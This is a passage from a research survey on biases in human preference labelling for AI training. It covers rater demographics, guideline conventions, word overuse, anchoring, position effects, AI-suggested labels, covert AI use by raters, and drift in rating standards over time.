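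Ratings that Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) can be used to test these explanations. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated how far they agreed that replies were toxic, helpful, sensitive, emotionally aware or stereotyped. Men found replies less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Black participants found them more sensitive and more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives differed from liberals in the same way. A group that simply agreed with more statements would have given higher ratings on all five qualities. No group did, so differences in how groups used the scale are an unlikely explanation. The groups may still have interpreted "emotionally aware" differently, even though everyone received a definition.

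Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, which is not visible in the averages. For toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority votes. This supports keeping minority ratings, but not conclusively, because each reply had about three raters, so majority voting also left much less training data.

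### Conventions that come with the job

Some conventions are unrelated to raters' backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* tasks, which ask for raters' own views, from *prescriptive* tasks, in which raters apply a written rule. Disagreement in a descriptive task may be what the researchers wanted to find. In a prescriptive task, it means that a rater misapplied the rule or that the rule was unclear.

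In one study, 60 people randomly assigned to three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and judged whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered that same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
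|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because assignment was random, the guidelines must have caused most of the difference. Near-unanimous labels may therefore reflect the guidelines and show little of what raters think. The short definition had no such effect, which suggests that people given a vague rule fall back on their own views.

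PRISM was purely descriptive, but preference labelling often mixes the two kinds of task. OpenAI's guide calls for "appropriately warm" replies, which sets a rule but leaves raters to decide how much warmth is appropriate. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. When a rater marks a reply down, nobody can later tell whether they were following the company's rule or their own taste.

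Entry tests for raters can make a convention look like a consensus. Suppose a test has 20 comparisons, six of which depend on whether a reply should hedge, and the pass mark is 75%. A careful applicant who disagrees with the company only about hedging scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, and fails, while a careless applicant who likes hedging and makes four mistakes scores 80% and passes. The raters who remain will agree about hedging, and the company may conclude that people in general like it.

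Reviewers can then reinforce the convention, much as partners shifted people's judgements in the laboratory. People may copy members of their own group even when groups are assigned at random. *Copy the In-group* (Montrey and Shultz, 2021) describes an online guessing game with randomly assigned groups, in which 62% of players' agreements with earlier players were with members of their own group. Raters on a labelling team have more reason to conform, since a reviewer's verdict can affect their pay.

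One advantage of a written rule over an unwritten convention is that outsiders can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues see this as a benefit of prescriptive labelling, but it disappears when companies keep their guidelines private. An unwritten convention is harder to defend. If raters learn from one another that hedged replies are safer to approve, the habit may reflect neither what the company wanted nor what the raters would want for themselves.

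### A slight preference for certain words

AI assistants overuse some words, such as "underscore" and "nuanced". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters' preferences could be the cause. They started with two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had received further training, some of it on human preferences.

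Juzek and Ward took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots became common, and had a Base model and an Instruct model each write the second half of every abstract from the first. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on preferences, because Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe replies, though Juzek and Ward think those steps are unlikely to have caused the overuse.

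The researchers next made pairs of texts for people to judge. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They scored each version by adding up how much more often Instruct used each of its words than Base did. One "nuanced" added 8.3 and one "underscore" added 2.8. They discarded versions with any of 21 notorious words, including "delve", and paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one. They kept 30 pairs, in which the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2, the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7, and the lengths were nearly equal.

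They then recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. To imitate the workforce that AI companies often hire, they chose countries in Africa, Asia and other parts of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% of the recruits were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person judged 20 of the pairs, with the sides shuffled, and five further items that checked attention and English.

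Of the 4,039 ratings Juzek and Ward kept, 52.4% favoured the text rich in overused words, a gap of only about 0.1 in Bradley–Terry scores. They report that a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if people had no preference. But that test treats every rating as independent, and the ratings came from only 213 people, who gave about 19 each. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the significance test they report for it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the result 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

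The preference also reversed where the richer text contained "nuanced". People chose those texts 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other richer texts. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out. The result fits poorly with their explanation, since "nuanced" is the word whose use rose most between Base and Instruct. Still, people's tastes may have changed since Meta collected its labels, as the word became associated with AI.

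The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 recruits (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks, and note that other online studies have lost similar proportions. Removing careless answers made sense because they would have hidden a real preference. However, hurried raters are part of the workforce the experiment was meant to represent, and hurrying may be one reason for the preference.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the raters' background from that of the task, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere and gave everyone the same job. Juzek and Ward suggest several explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common. Raters may also come from places where such words are ordinary in formal writing. Or anyone skimming an unfamiliar abstract might take impressive words as a sign of quality. If the last explanation is right,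 the preference is closer to an error, because the rater was looking for good writing and judged it by an unreliable sign.

### Did "delve" come from Nigerian raters?

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He said African workers had passed the habit on to the AI, producing "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". This is plausible because raters write example answers as well as choosing between replies, and people may prefer familiar wording.

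In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for the words ChatGPT overuses in a collection of English from different countries and found no sign that they were especially common in any one variety. This is weak evidence about "delve" itself, because most countries' sections contain only about a million words. Ugwuanyi (2026) reports in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in online news between 2018 and 2022. At that rate, a million-word section would typically contain one or two examples, so even a threefold difference between countries could go unnoticed.

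Ugwuanyi searched that much larger collection of news and found that "delve into" was most common in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top users. This undermines the idea that the word is distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, who was writing about business English and compared Nigeria with England and the United States.

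In another experiment from Juzek and Ward's 2024 study, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When one version's first sentence contained "delve", about 58% preferred the other version. For the remaining abstracts, participants showed no significant preference. By then many of them may have recognized "delve" as a mark of ChatGPT, so their choices are weak evidence of what raters liked two years earlier.

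Ugwuanyi also objects to the attitudes behind the claim. Hern called the resemblance between African English and AI writing "the final indignity", which Ugwuanyi takes to imply that sounding African is undesirable. More generously, Hern may have worried that people would mistake Africans' writing for a machine's. That worry had some basis, since the American investor Paul Graham had just treated "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT, and Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school.

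Raters' own English may have less influence than either side assumes. Ugwuanyi cites interviews in which data workers in India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere said that strict quality rules based on Western norms constrained them. If so, the rules may suppress the habits that the "delve" theory says the job spreads. The theory's claim that ChatGPT got the word from Nigerian raters remains unproven. If true, it would show that raters' tastes differ from those of some users, which is no reason to call the raters' English wrong.

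### Telling an error from a value

A developer can often find out why two groups disagree by changing one thing at a time. If they disagree about which reply is more "helpful", the developer can ask separately which is more informative and which is more supportive. If the groups agree on both, they had understood "helpful" differently. The developer could then ask people in each group which reply they would want for themselves. If the groups disagree again, they want different things, and a clearer question won't remove the disagreement.

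If randomly assigned raters take up the hedging that their guidelines or reviewers favour, the convention comes from the job. A company could then check which answers those raters choose as ordinary users some weeks after the work ends. Raters who go back to preferring direct answers were applying a rule, while those who still prefer hedged ones may have acquired a taste for them.

For the overused words, an experiment could recruit people in Nigeria and Britain and give half of each group plenty of time and the other half very little. If background explains the preference, the Nigerian group will favour texts with more of these words more than the British group does, however much time they have. If skimming explains it, hurried people in both countries will favour those texts and unhurried people won't. Because the effect is small, the study would need about 6,800 independent ratings in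 each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference between them.

Some gaps could pass all these tests and still be errors. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that raters who aren't Black are more likely than Black raters to call African American English toxic. Those raters might understand the question, have plenty of time and give the same answer as users. In that case, calling their judgement a bias depends on the moral claim that a speaker's dialect shouldn't count against what they say. The same claim would apply to marking down a Nigerian writer for using "delve".

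## Do earlier items and suggestions pull later labels?

Raters with no shared background or employer can still lean the same way if earlier items or something on the screen influences them. In laboratory studies, earlier items shifted judgements of later ones, sometimes towards the earlier items and sometimes away from them. Most of the evidence from paid labelling comes from web search, because search companies have long paid people to score how well a page answers a query. Those raters score single pages, so the findings apply more directly to ratings of single replies, such as marks out of seven, than to choices between two replies.

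### The first label of a session

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 labels that Microsoft had collected from almost 600 raters in the normal course of running its search engine, Bing. The raters marked each web page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test, and Microsoft audited their work against that of peers and specialists. It paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing.

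They split each rater's work into sessions, starting a new one after any break of more than an hour, and compared later labels with the first. In sessions that began with a "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common and "bad" ones 13% less common. In sessions that began with a "bad", later "bad" labels were 9% more common and "perfect" ones 14% less common. Later "good" labels were 7% more common after a first "good", and "excellent" labels 5% more common after a first "excellent", but "fair" labels were not more common after a first "fair". These changes are relative, so if one label in ten is normally "perfect", a 47% rise makes it about one in seven.

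Part of this pattern may come from differences in generosity among Bing's raters rather than from anchoring. In a related analysis, individual raters' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 out of 100. A generous rater is likely to start with "perfect" and keep using it, whether or not the first page influences later labels.

The way the effect faded is better evidence of anchoring. The later a label came in a session, the less likely it was to match the first, until the chance levelled off some time after the tenth label. Raters' generosity can't explain this decline, because a generous rater is presumably as generous on the thirtieth page as on the second. Microsoft also shuffled queries and pages within sessions, so neighbouring pages were unlikely to be of similar quality, although it could shuffle only the items available at the time. But an influence that lasts about ten items can't raise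 the number of "perfect" labels by 47% throughout a long session, so much of that increase probably reflects differences between raters.

The first label may not be special either, because the same decline would appear if each label affected only the next one. If each label passed on half of its influence, the second label would show half of the first one's effect, the third a quarter, and the eleventh about a thousandth. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study of search ratings that fits this account, in which marking one document as relevant made the same label 22% more likely for the next. If raters just need ten items to settle in, a company can discard the first ten labels of each session, but that wouldn't remove an influence that passes from label to label through the whole session.

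### Pull or contrast

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, tested how rating one page affects the label given to the next. They took three pages for each of 400 Bing queries and hired 220 raters in three groups. One group rated only the target page, while the other two first rated another page for the same query. Raters labelled pages bad, good or perfect. Three people in each group rated every page, and the majority decided its label. After a "good" or "perfect" page, a relevant target was most likely to get the same label. After a "bad" page, raters were less likely to call the target bad than raters who saw only the target.

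The effect of a "good" page is far too large to be chance. The other two results are weaker than the article suggests, because its probabilities are calculated for two possible labels and the raters had three. With three, chance alone would produce differences this large about 1% of the time after a "bad" page and 3% of the time after a "perfect" one. Generous raters could again explain some of the pull, since the same people marked both the first page and the target, but generosity can't explain why a bad page made the next one look better.

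In an experiment with longer runs of documents, the effect went the other way. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, had people rate twenty documents of high, medium or low quality, and then 28 more. On the later documents, people who had started with high-quality ones gave lower marks than people who had started with low-quality ones. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, a tenth of the distance between the lowest and highest marks. By comparison, Thomas and colleagues say successive versions of Bing usually differ by at most a few points out of 100.

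| Study | What came before the label | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The first page of a session with mixed queries | Towards the first label, fading after about ten items |
| Shokouhi and colleagues | One page for the same query | Towards "good" or "perfect", away from "bad" |
| Scholer and colleagues | Twenty documents on the same topic | Away from their quality |

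Shokouhi and colleagues think the number of earlier items explains the disagreement. Seeing one page hardly changes what a rater expects of pages in general, but the rater may still expect the next one to resemble it. After twenty excellent pages, the rater expects more of every page, so an ordinary one seems poor. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which tests for the same effect in language models that rate documents, describes the earlier documents as setting a threshold for the later ones.

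Both forces could be at work in every session. Suppose pages are normally worth 60, and a rater raises each score by a tenth of the previous page's excess over 60 and lowers it by three-tenths of the last twenty pages' average excess over 60. After a single page worth 90, the previous page adds 3 points to the next score, while the twenty-page average has risen by only 1.5 and takes off 0.45, for a net rise of about 2.5 points. After twenty pages worth 90, the previous page still adds 3 points, but the average has risen by 30 and takes off 9, for a net fall of 6 points. These weights are invented, and they don't explain why a single "bad" page had the opposite effect to a "good" one.

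Thomas and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on work by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich. A rater makes a reasonable guess at the first page's score, then adjusts it for any difference they notice in the next page. If the difference is hard to see, the second score stays close to the first. If so, the pull should appear between pages of similar quality and be weak or absent between obviously different ones. This would also explain why Shokouhi and colleagues found the strongest pull after "good" pages, which raters can easily confuse with "perfect" ones.

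In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) paid raters to score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). In an interview afterwards, one rater said that seeing several subjective texts in a row may have led them to look for signs of objectivity, and so to score the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it fits Scholer and colleagues' result.

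If the number of items determines the direction of the bias, its effect on ratings of AI replies depends on how a company arranges the work. A rater who spends a week on one very warm model would become harder to impress with warmth, while a rater whose queue mixes several models would mostly be influenced by the last reply, and less strongly.

Users may be subject to the same effects. Shokouhi and colleagues also analysed six weeks of Bing's logs from the United States. When someone left the first page within 15 seconds, they left the second just as quickly 46% more often than if the two visits were unrelated. Poor search results would produce the same pattern, so the researchers compared the same page for the same query when people opened it first and when they opened it after another page. The earlier page still made a difference. Some of that difference could come from impatient people,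 who leave every page quickly. Still, a developer who learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should allow for the possibility that a user's rating of one reply depends partly on the reply before it.

### Questions on the same form

A rater's own answers to earlier questions can matter as much as earlier items. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labeling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Each tweet received three labels per version, and all versions gave the same definitions. Raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive when both questions were on one screen. They marked between 28% and 34% as hate speech and between 54% and 59% as offensive when the questions were on separate screens.

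The order of the questions also affected the labels. Some raters answered one question for all their tweets, then the other question for the same tweets. Hate speech labels fell from 33.5% when that question came first to 31.8% when it came second, and offensive language labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters may have done the second half less carefully, so this isn't clear evidence of anchoring. But raters were assigned to versions of the form at random, which means the form caused the differences, and everyone who used a given version was exposed to the same influence.

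Forms for rating AI replies often contain several questions, as OpenAI's did in 2022. Someone who has just checked a reply for harm may give caution more weight in the overall rating, although nobody appears to have tested this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues more generally that feedback reflects both people's preferences and the interface that collects them.

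### Suggestions from an AI

Companies can save effort by having an AI propose a label for a person to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning they recorded their predictions in advance. In it, 410 people gave more than 7,000 sets of labels to excerpts from community conversations. Half of the excerpts came from discussions in New York about Covid vaccines, and half from conversations in Boston before a mayoral election. The main tests used the New York excerpts, for which raters marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people judged each excerpt.

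Some raters worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Raters took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with it. The helped groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers than the unaided raters and failed simple checks of understanding no more often.

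Without suggestions, a majority of the five raters chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When raters saw GPT-4's picks, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers presented the suggestions. All five raters chose GPT-4's theme 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the form had already highlighted it. One theme, basing a vaccine decision on data, went from 4 cases to 19, which moved it from the rarest of the personal motives to one of the most common.

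Suggestions may sometimes have helped by reminding people of a theme they would have overlooked among the 20, but the experiment can't show how often because the excerpts had no agreed right answers. The researchers also tested suggestions from Meta's Llama, and found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other than either did with unaided people. This suggests that the two models shared an interpretation of some themes that differed from people's, and that their suggestions led people to adopt it.

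Testing the model against these labels then gives a misleading result. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. If preference labels worked like this, a developer who showed raters a reward model's choices and then tested the reward model on the raters' labels would mostly measure how persuasive the suggestions were.

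In an earlier study, suggestions seemed to make raters much more accurate. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting, opposing, commenting on or unrelated to government measures. Students without suggestions agreed with experts on 71% of test tweets, while students given suggestions from a fixed model agreed on 91%. However, the model had been trained on the experts' labels for 200 tweets, including the test tweets, and its suggestions matched the experts 97% of the time. On expert-labelled tweets held back from its training, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students. The study therefore shows that students follow good suggestions but provides little evidence about how they respond to bad ones.

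The two studies agree that suggestions have a strong effect, so the quality of a suggestion matters more than having a person check it. For a request with a right answer, a good suggestion could make labels more accurate. When raters choose between two sensible replies to a career question, nobody can say whether the suggestion was right, and unsure raters have the least reason to resist it. Schroeder and colleagues studied inexperienced raters on a subjective task, and they acknowledge that experts might resist more.

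### Raters who use AI themselves

Raters can also introduce suggestions themselves by using AI. In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught", though nobody has published a count. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid raters from using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

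The reviewers who look for AI use aren't allowed to use detection software, which OpenAI's project documents describe as unreliable. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell raters what made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear in written critiques, but a preference label is a single click with no prose to inspect. Checking speed would catch a rater who pastes replies into a chatbot and immediately copies its verdict. It might miss one who reads the chatbot's opinion before deciding, since suggestions didn't make Schroeder and colleagues' raters any faster.

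The effect of covert AI use on the labels depends on how AI preferences differ from people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language models as raters in several languages, the models chose the longer of two replies in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%. The gap was 9.1 points when one reply was at least twice as long as the other. If a tenth of all labels came from such models, the share of comparisons won by the longer reply would rise by only about half a point overall and about 0.9 points for those more unequal pairs, so covert use would have to be common to change this measure much.

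But the usual quality checks might not catch raters who use AI. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three language models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. Combining these figures with the 73% agreement among OpenAI's early raters gives only a rough estimate, since the data differ. If 30% of a pool used AI, an honest rater would agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 72% of the time (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 70), and an AI user about 73% (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 80). A check that rewards agreement would then slightly favour the AI users. If they all used the same chatbot, a smaller share of them would be enough to cause this problem, because they would agree with one another more often.

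### What comparing two replies protects against

Asking raters to compare replies removes some of these effects, because a rater's overall strictness cancels out. The contrast that Scholer and colleagues measured would disappear if a run of good documents only made raters stricter about everything. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the Bradley–Terry formula in a form that makes the condition clear. If s stands for the rater's condition at the time, such as distress after hours of difficult material, then

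P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A(s) − r_B(s))))

The rater's condition affects the choice only if it changes the gap between the two scores. Suppose B is warmer than A and leads by 0.2, so that 55% of raters choose it. If upsetting work makes raters value warmth more and adds 0.5 to B's score alone, 67% will choose it.

The upsetting work could come from a different task. In a wider analysis of Microsoft's labelling platform, Thomas and colleagues found that more than half of the raters worked on more than one kind of task within any twelve minutes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that AI raters' employers may likewise move them between labelling harmful content and comparing replies. They did not measure the effect, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. A company that shuffles its preference queue would still miss the influence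 of whatever task its raters did before it.

Comparing replies also introduces a position bias, because one reply has to be on the left or come first. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two copies of a page of search results, one on a normal white background and the other on a neon green that made the text hard to read. 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left, and 21% when it was on the right. In Bradley–Terry terms, the white page led by about 0.75 when it was on the right and 1.3 when it was on the left. Showing each arrangement equally often gives a lead of about 1.0.

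Experienced raters showed a much smaller effect. Across more than 50,000 labels for about 5,000 pairs of results pages, with each pair shown five times in each left-right order, the page on the left gained about 2%. Even with so many labels, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A 2% advantage matters little when one page is clearly better, but it could decide a comparison between two nearly identical versions of a search engine or an assistant.

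There is less direct evidence for chatbot replies, and the clearest results concern AI raters. In *PRIMEAPE*, language models judged each pair in both orders. They picked whichever reply came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%, so position alone decided about a fifth of comparisons. The lean towards the first reply was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, by contrast, three models leaned towards the second reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

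People in the same dataset chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. This is only weak evidence that position had no effect, because shuffling recorded pairs would produce an even split even if people had favoured one side. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a better comparison in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people talk to four chatbots side by side in random positions, and had GPT-4o simulate each person in a copy of the experiment. The simulated people showed larger position biases than the real ones. Together with Dsouza and Kovatchev's earlier result, in which the first replies may have been better, this suggests that position has a modest effect on human preference labels and that shuffling can deal with most of it. Labels from raters who secretly use AI may depend more strongly on position.

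Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of familiarity, because a style is equally familiar on either side. Bing's raters gave about half a point more, out of 100, for each earlier page they had seen from the same website, or about 2 points more by the fifth page. Thomas and colleagues argue that pages arrived in no particular order and had no reason to improve. But only sites that search engines return often can appear five times, and those sites may be better. The researchers don't describe an adjustment for this, so familiarity may explain only part of the rise. If the effect carries over to comparisons of assistants, raters who have all spent weeks reading one assistant's replies would all slightly favour its phrasing over a new assistant's.

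Showing raters more replies at once can also bias their labels. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by the computer scientist Carsten Eickhoff in which seeing a third document changed how people rated the first two. Eickhoff chose the documents to provoke the effect, so it was probably larger than in normal work. OpenAI's early raters ranked up to nine replies at once, and training treated each ranking as a set of separate pairs. If a very long reply made a fairly long one seem concise, that impression would affect the pair comparing the fairly long reply with a short one, and the reward model would train on that pair without any record of the third reply.

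## Do raters' standards move over time?

The influence of one reply on the rating of the next fades after a few items. A rater's standard can also shift more slowly, over a working day, a project or several years. If the standards of a whole workforce shift in the same direction, labels from different periods will differ in a consistent direction.

### Hours and days

Thomas and colleagues found that the marks Bing's raters gave web pages varied with the rater's local time. On a scale from 0 to 100, average marks ranged from 3.8 points below the overall average to 2.7 above it, depending on the hour. They were lowest between two and six in the morning and highest from the morning to the early afternoon. The statistical model accounted for how generous each rater usually was, so the pattern isn't just due to stricter people working at night.

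Marks also varied by about two points over the week, and the pattern differed by country. Raters in the United States were much more generous at weekends, raters in China less so, and raters in Spain gave very low marks on Mondays.

Within a session, marks rose by 1.09 points an hour. Successive marks also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Practice could explain the speed, but not the rise in marks. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired raters find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. At night, marks instead fell the longer people worked.

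In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality scores, which usually varies by about 0.1 points, fell by about 1.5 almost overnight. Most of the fall came from raters in a few countries, where a major religious festival had just begun. When Microsoft collected more labels, the score returned to normal, so the search results had not become worse. Nobody interviewed the raters, and the festival is only a plausible cause, but many of them had shifted in the same direction at once.

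Differences between raters were much larger than any of these effects. Even after the researchers allowed for the time of day, the middle half of raters spanned 15 points. A company can cancel those differences by having the same people judge both of the systems it is comparing, but their standards may still shift if they judge one system before a festival and the other during it. Comparing two replies side by side helps with this, since a rater's overall strictness applies to both replies and cancels out.

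Tiredness could still affect comparisons by changing how people choose. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 small photographs in one session. One person's accuracy rose over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell and partly recovered. The researchers picked this person and two others because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

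*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three raters through seven batches of texts. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times in the last two batches. For two of the three, long runs of identical labels became more common in the batches where agreement between raters fell most steeply. If tired raters of AI replies kept clicking "left", shuffling the sides would turn the habit into random error, but a habit of choosing whichever reply looked longer would be a shared bias.

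### Weeks and months

Researchers who study exam marking call a change in an examiner's strictness *rater severity drift*. The usual statistical model of marking assumes that each examiner's severity stays the same. Later versions estimate it separately for each period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) also links each period's estimate to the one before, because an examiner's severity tends to be similar from one period to the next. Gradual drift is easy to miss because small daily changes can add up to a large change over a month.

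Search raters often disagree with their own earlier labels. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which raters saw a document almost identical to one they had already judged for the same topic, and gave it a different label 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection. In some collections, but not all, the chance of a different label rose with the time between the two judgments. Carelessness wouldn't produce that rise, because a careless rater is as likely to slip after an hour as after a month. The researchers thought raters might have forgotten the guidelines or changed their view of what counts as relevant.

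When a rater labels the same material twice, the labels can also shift in a regular way. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was much the same both times, but the changes from one label to the next fell a step apart. The study covers only one reader and three texts, but it shows how a person can see the same structure in a text and still draw the line between categories in a different place.

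Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) checked for drift in their labelling in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages containing "rather than" from research papers of 2019 and 2026, and marked whether each use annoyed them, without knowing the passage's year. In each of two batches, 40 passages from early in the batch appeared again later without the researchers being told. One researcher gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, and few labels changed to or from "annoying".

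How often they marked passages from 2026 papers as annoying also changed. They labelled the two batches on different days, and a third set some time later.

| Set | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Later set | 17.9% | 5.0% |

The second rater's rate rose from about 14 passages in 250 in the first batch to 40 in 400 in the second, but stayed flat within each batch. The hidden repeats couldn't reveal the rise because both copies of a passage were in the same batch. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, so the evidence for real drift is modest. The first rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, which fits the higher rate in the later set, but that set also included passages from papers written by AI, which may have affected what stood out. The two raters' rates didn't move together,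 so in a larger pool changes like theirs would partly cancel out.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

The most direct evidence on judgements of AI replies comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare replies from two unnamed models. They vote for either reply, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same, which were either fixed, dated versions published by the developer or finished models that anyone could download.

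The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among about 24,500 raters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They may have become used to better AI elsewhere or been different kinds of people. The site identifies raters by network address, so some of the raters in this analysis may be households or offices.

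Preferences between the two replies were much steadier. In 2024, when raters cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend. The figure had fallen during 2023, but that decline is based on few votes on a small set of models. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which a rater rejects both replies if neither reaches a minimum quality, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose reply A is worth 55 and reply B is worth 62. A rater with a minimum of 60 picks B, while a rater with a minimum of 65 says both are bad, although B is still the better reply.

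The rise may also have occurred because people began to ask harder questions. The data contain no text, but they include each prompt's language, whether it involved code or maths, and a difficulty tag assigned by a language model. The rise remained after the researchers allowed for all of these, and it was 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. It also remained when they allowed for changes to the website. When they used only prompts that many people had entered, which was the closest they came to asking the same question twice, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error included zero. Harder prompts could therefore account for part of the trend, though probably not all of it.

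The shift appeared in 17 of the 18 models with enough votes. Each of the 17 showed a significant rise on its own pairs, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. That average fell to 0.19 when the researchers subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs without the model, as expected if the change in standards was shared. The change doesn't seem to be a reaction to the previous vote, because raters weren't harsher after a vote that included a stronger model.

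This is partly reassuring for preference labels, because a developer who trains only on choices between two replies would have seen little drift in how often the generally stronger model won. But that average could hide changes in taste that cancel out. If raters had grown tired of long replies, strong models that write at length would have lost votes, while strong models that write briefly would have gained them. The data include the length of every reply, so a researcher could test whether the longer reply's advantage changed from month to month.

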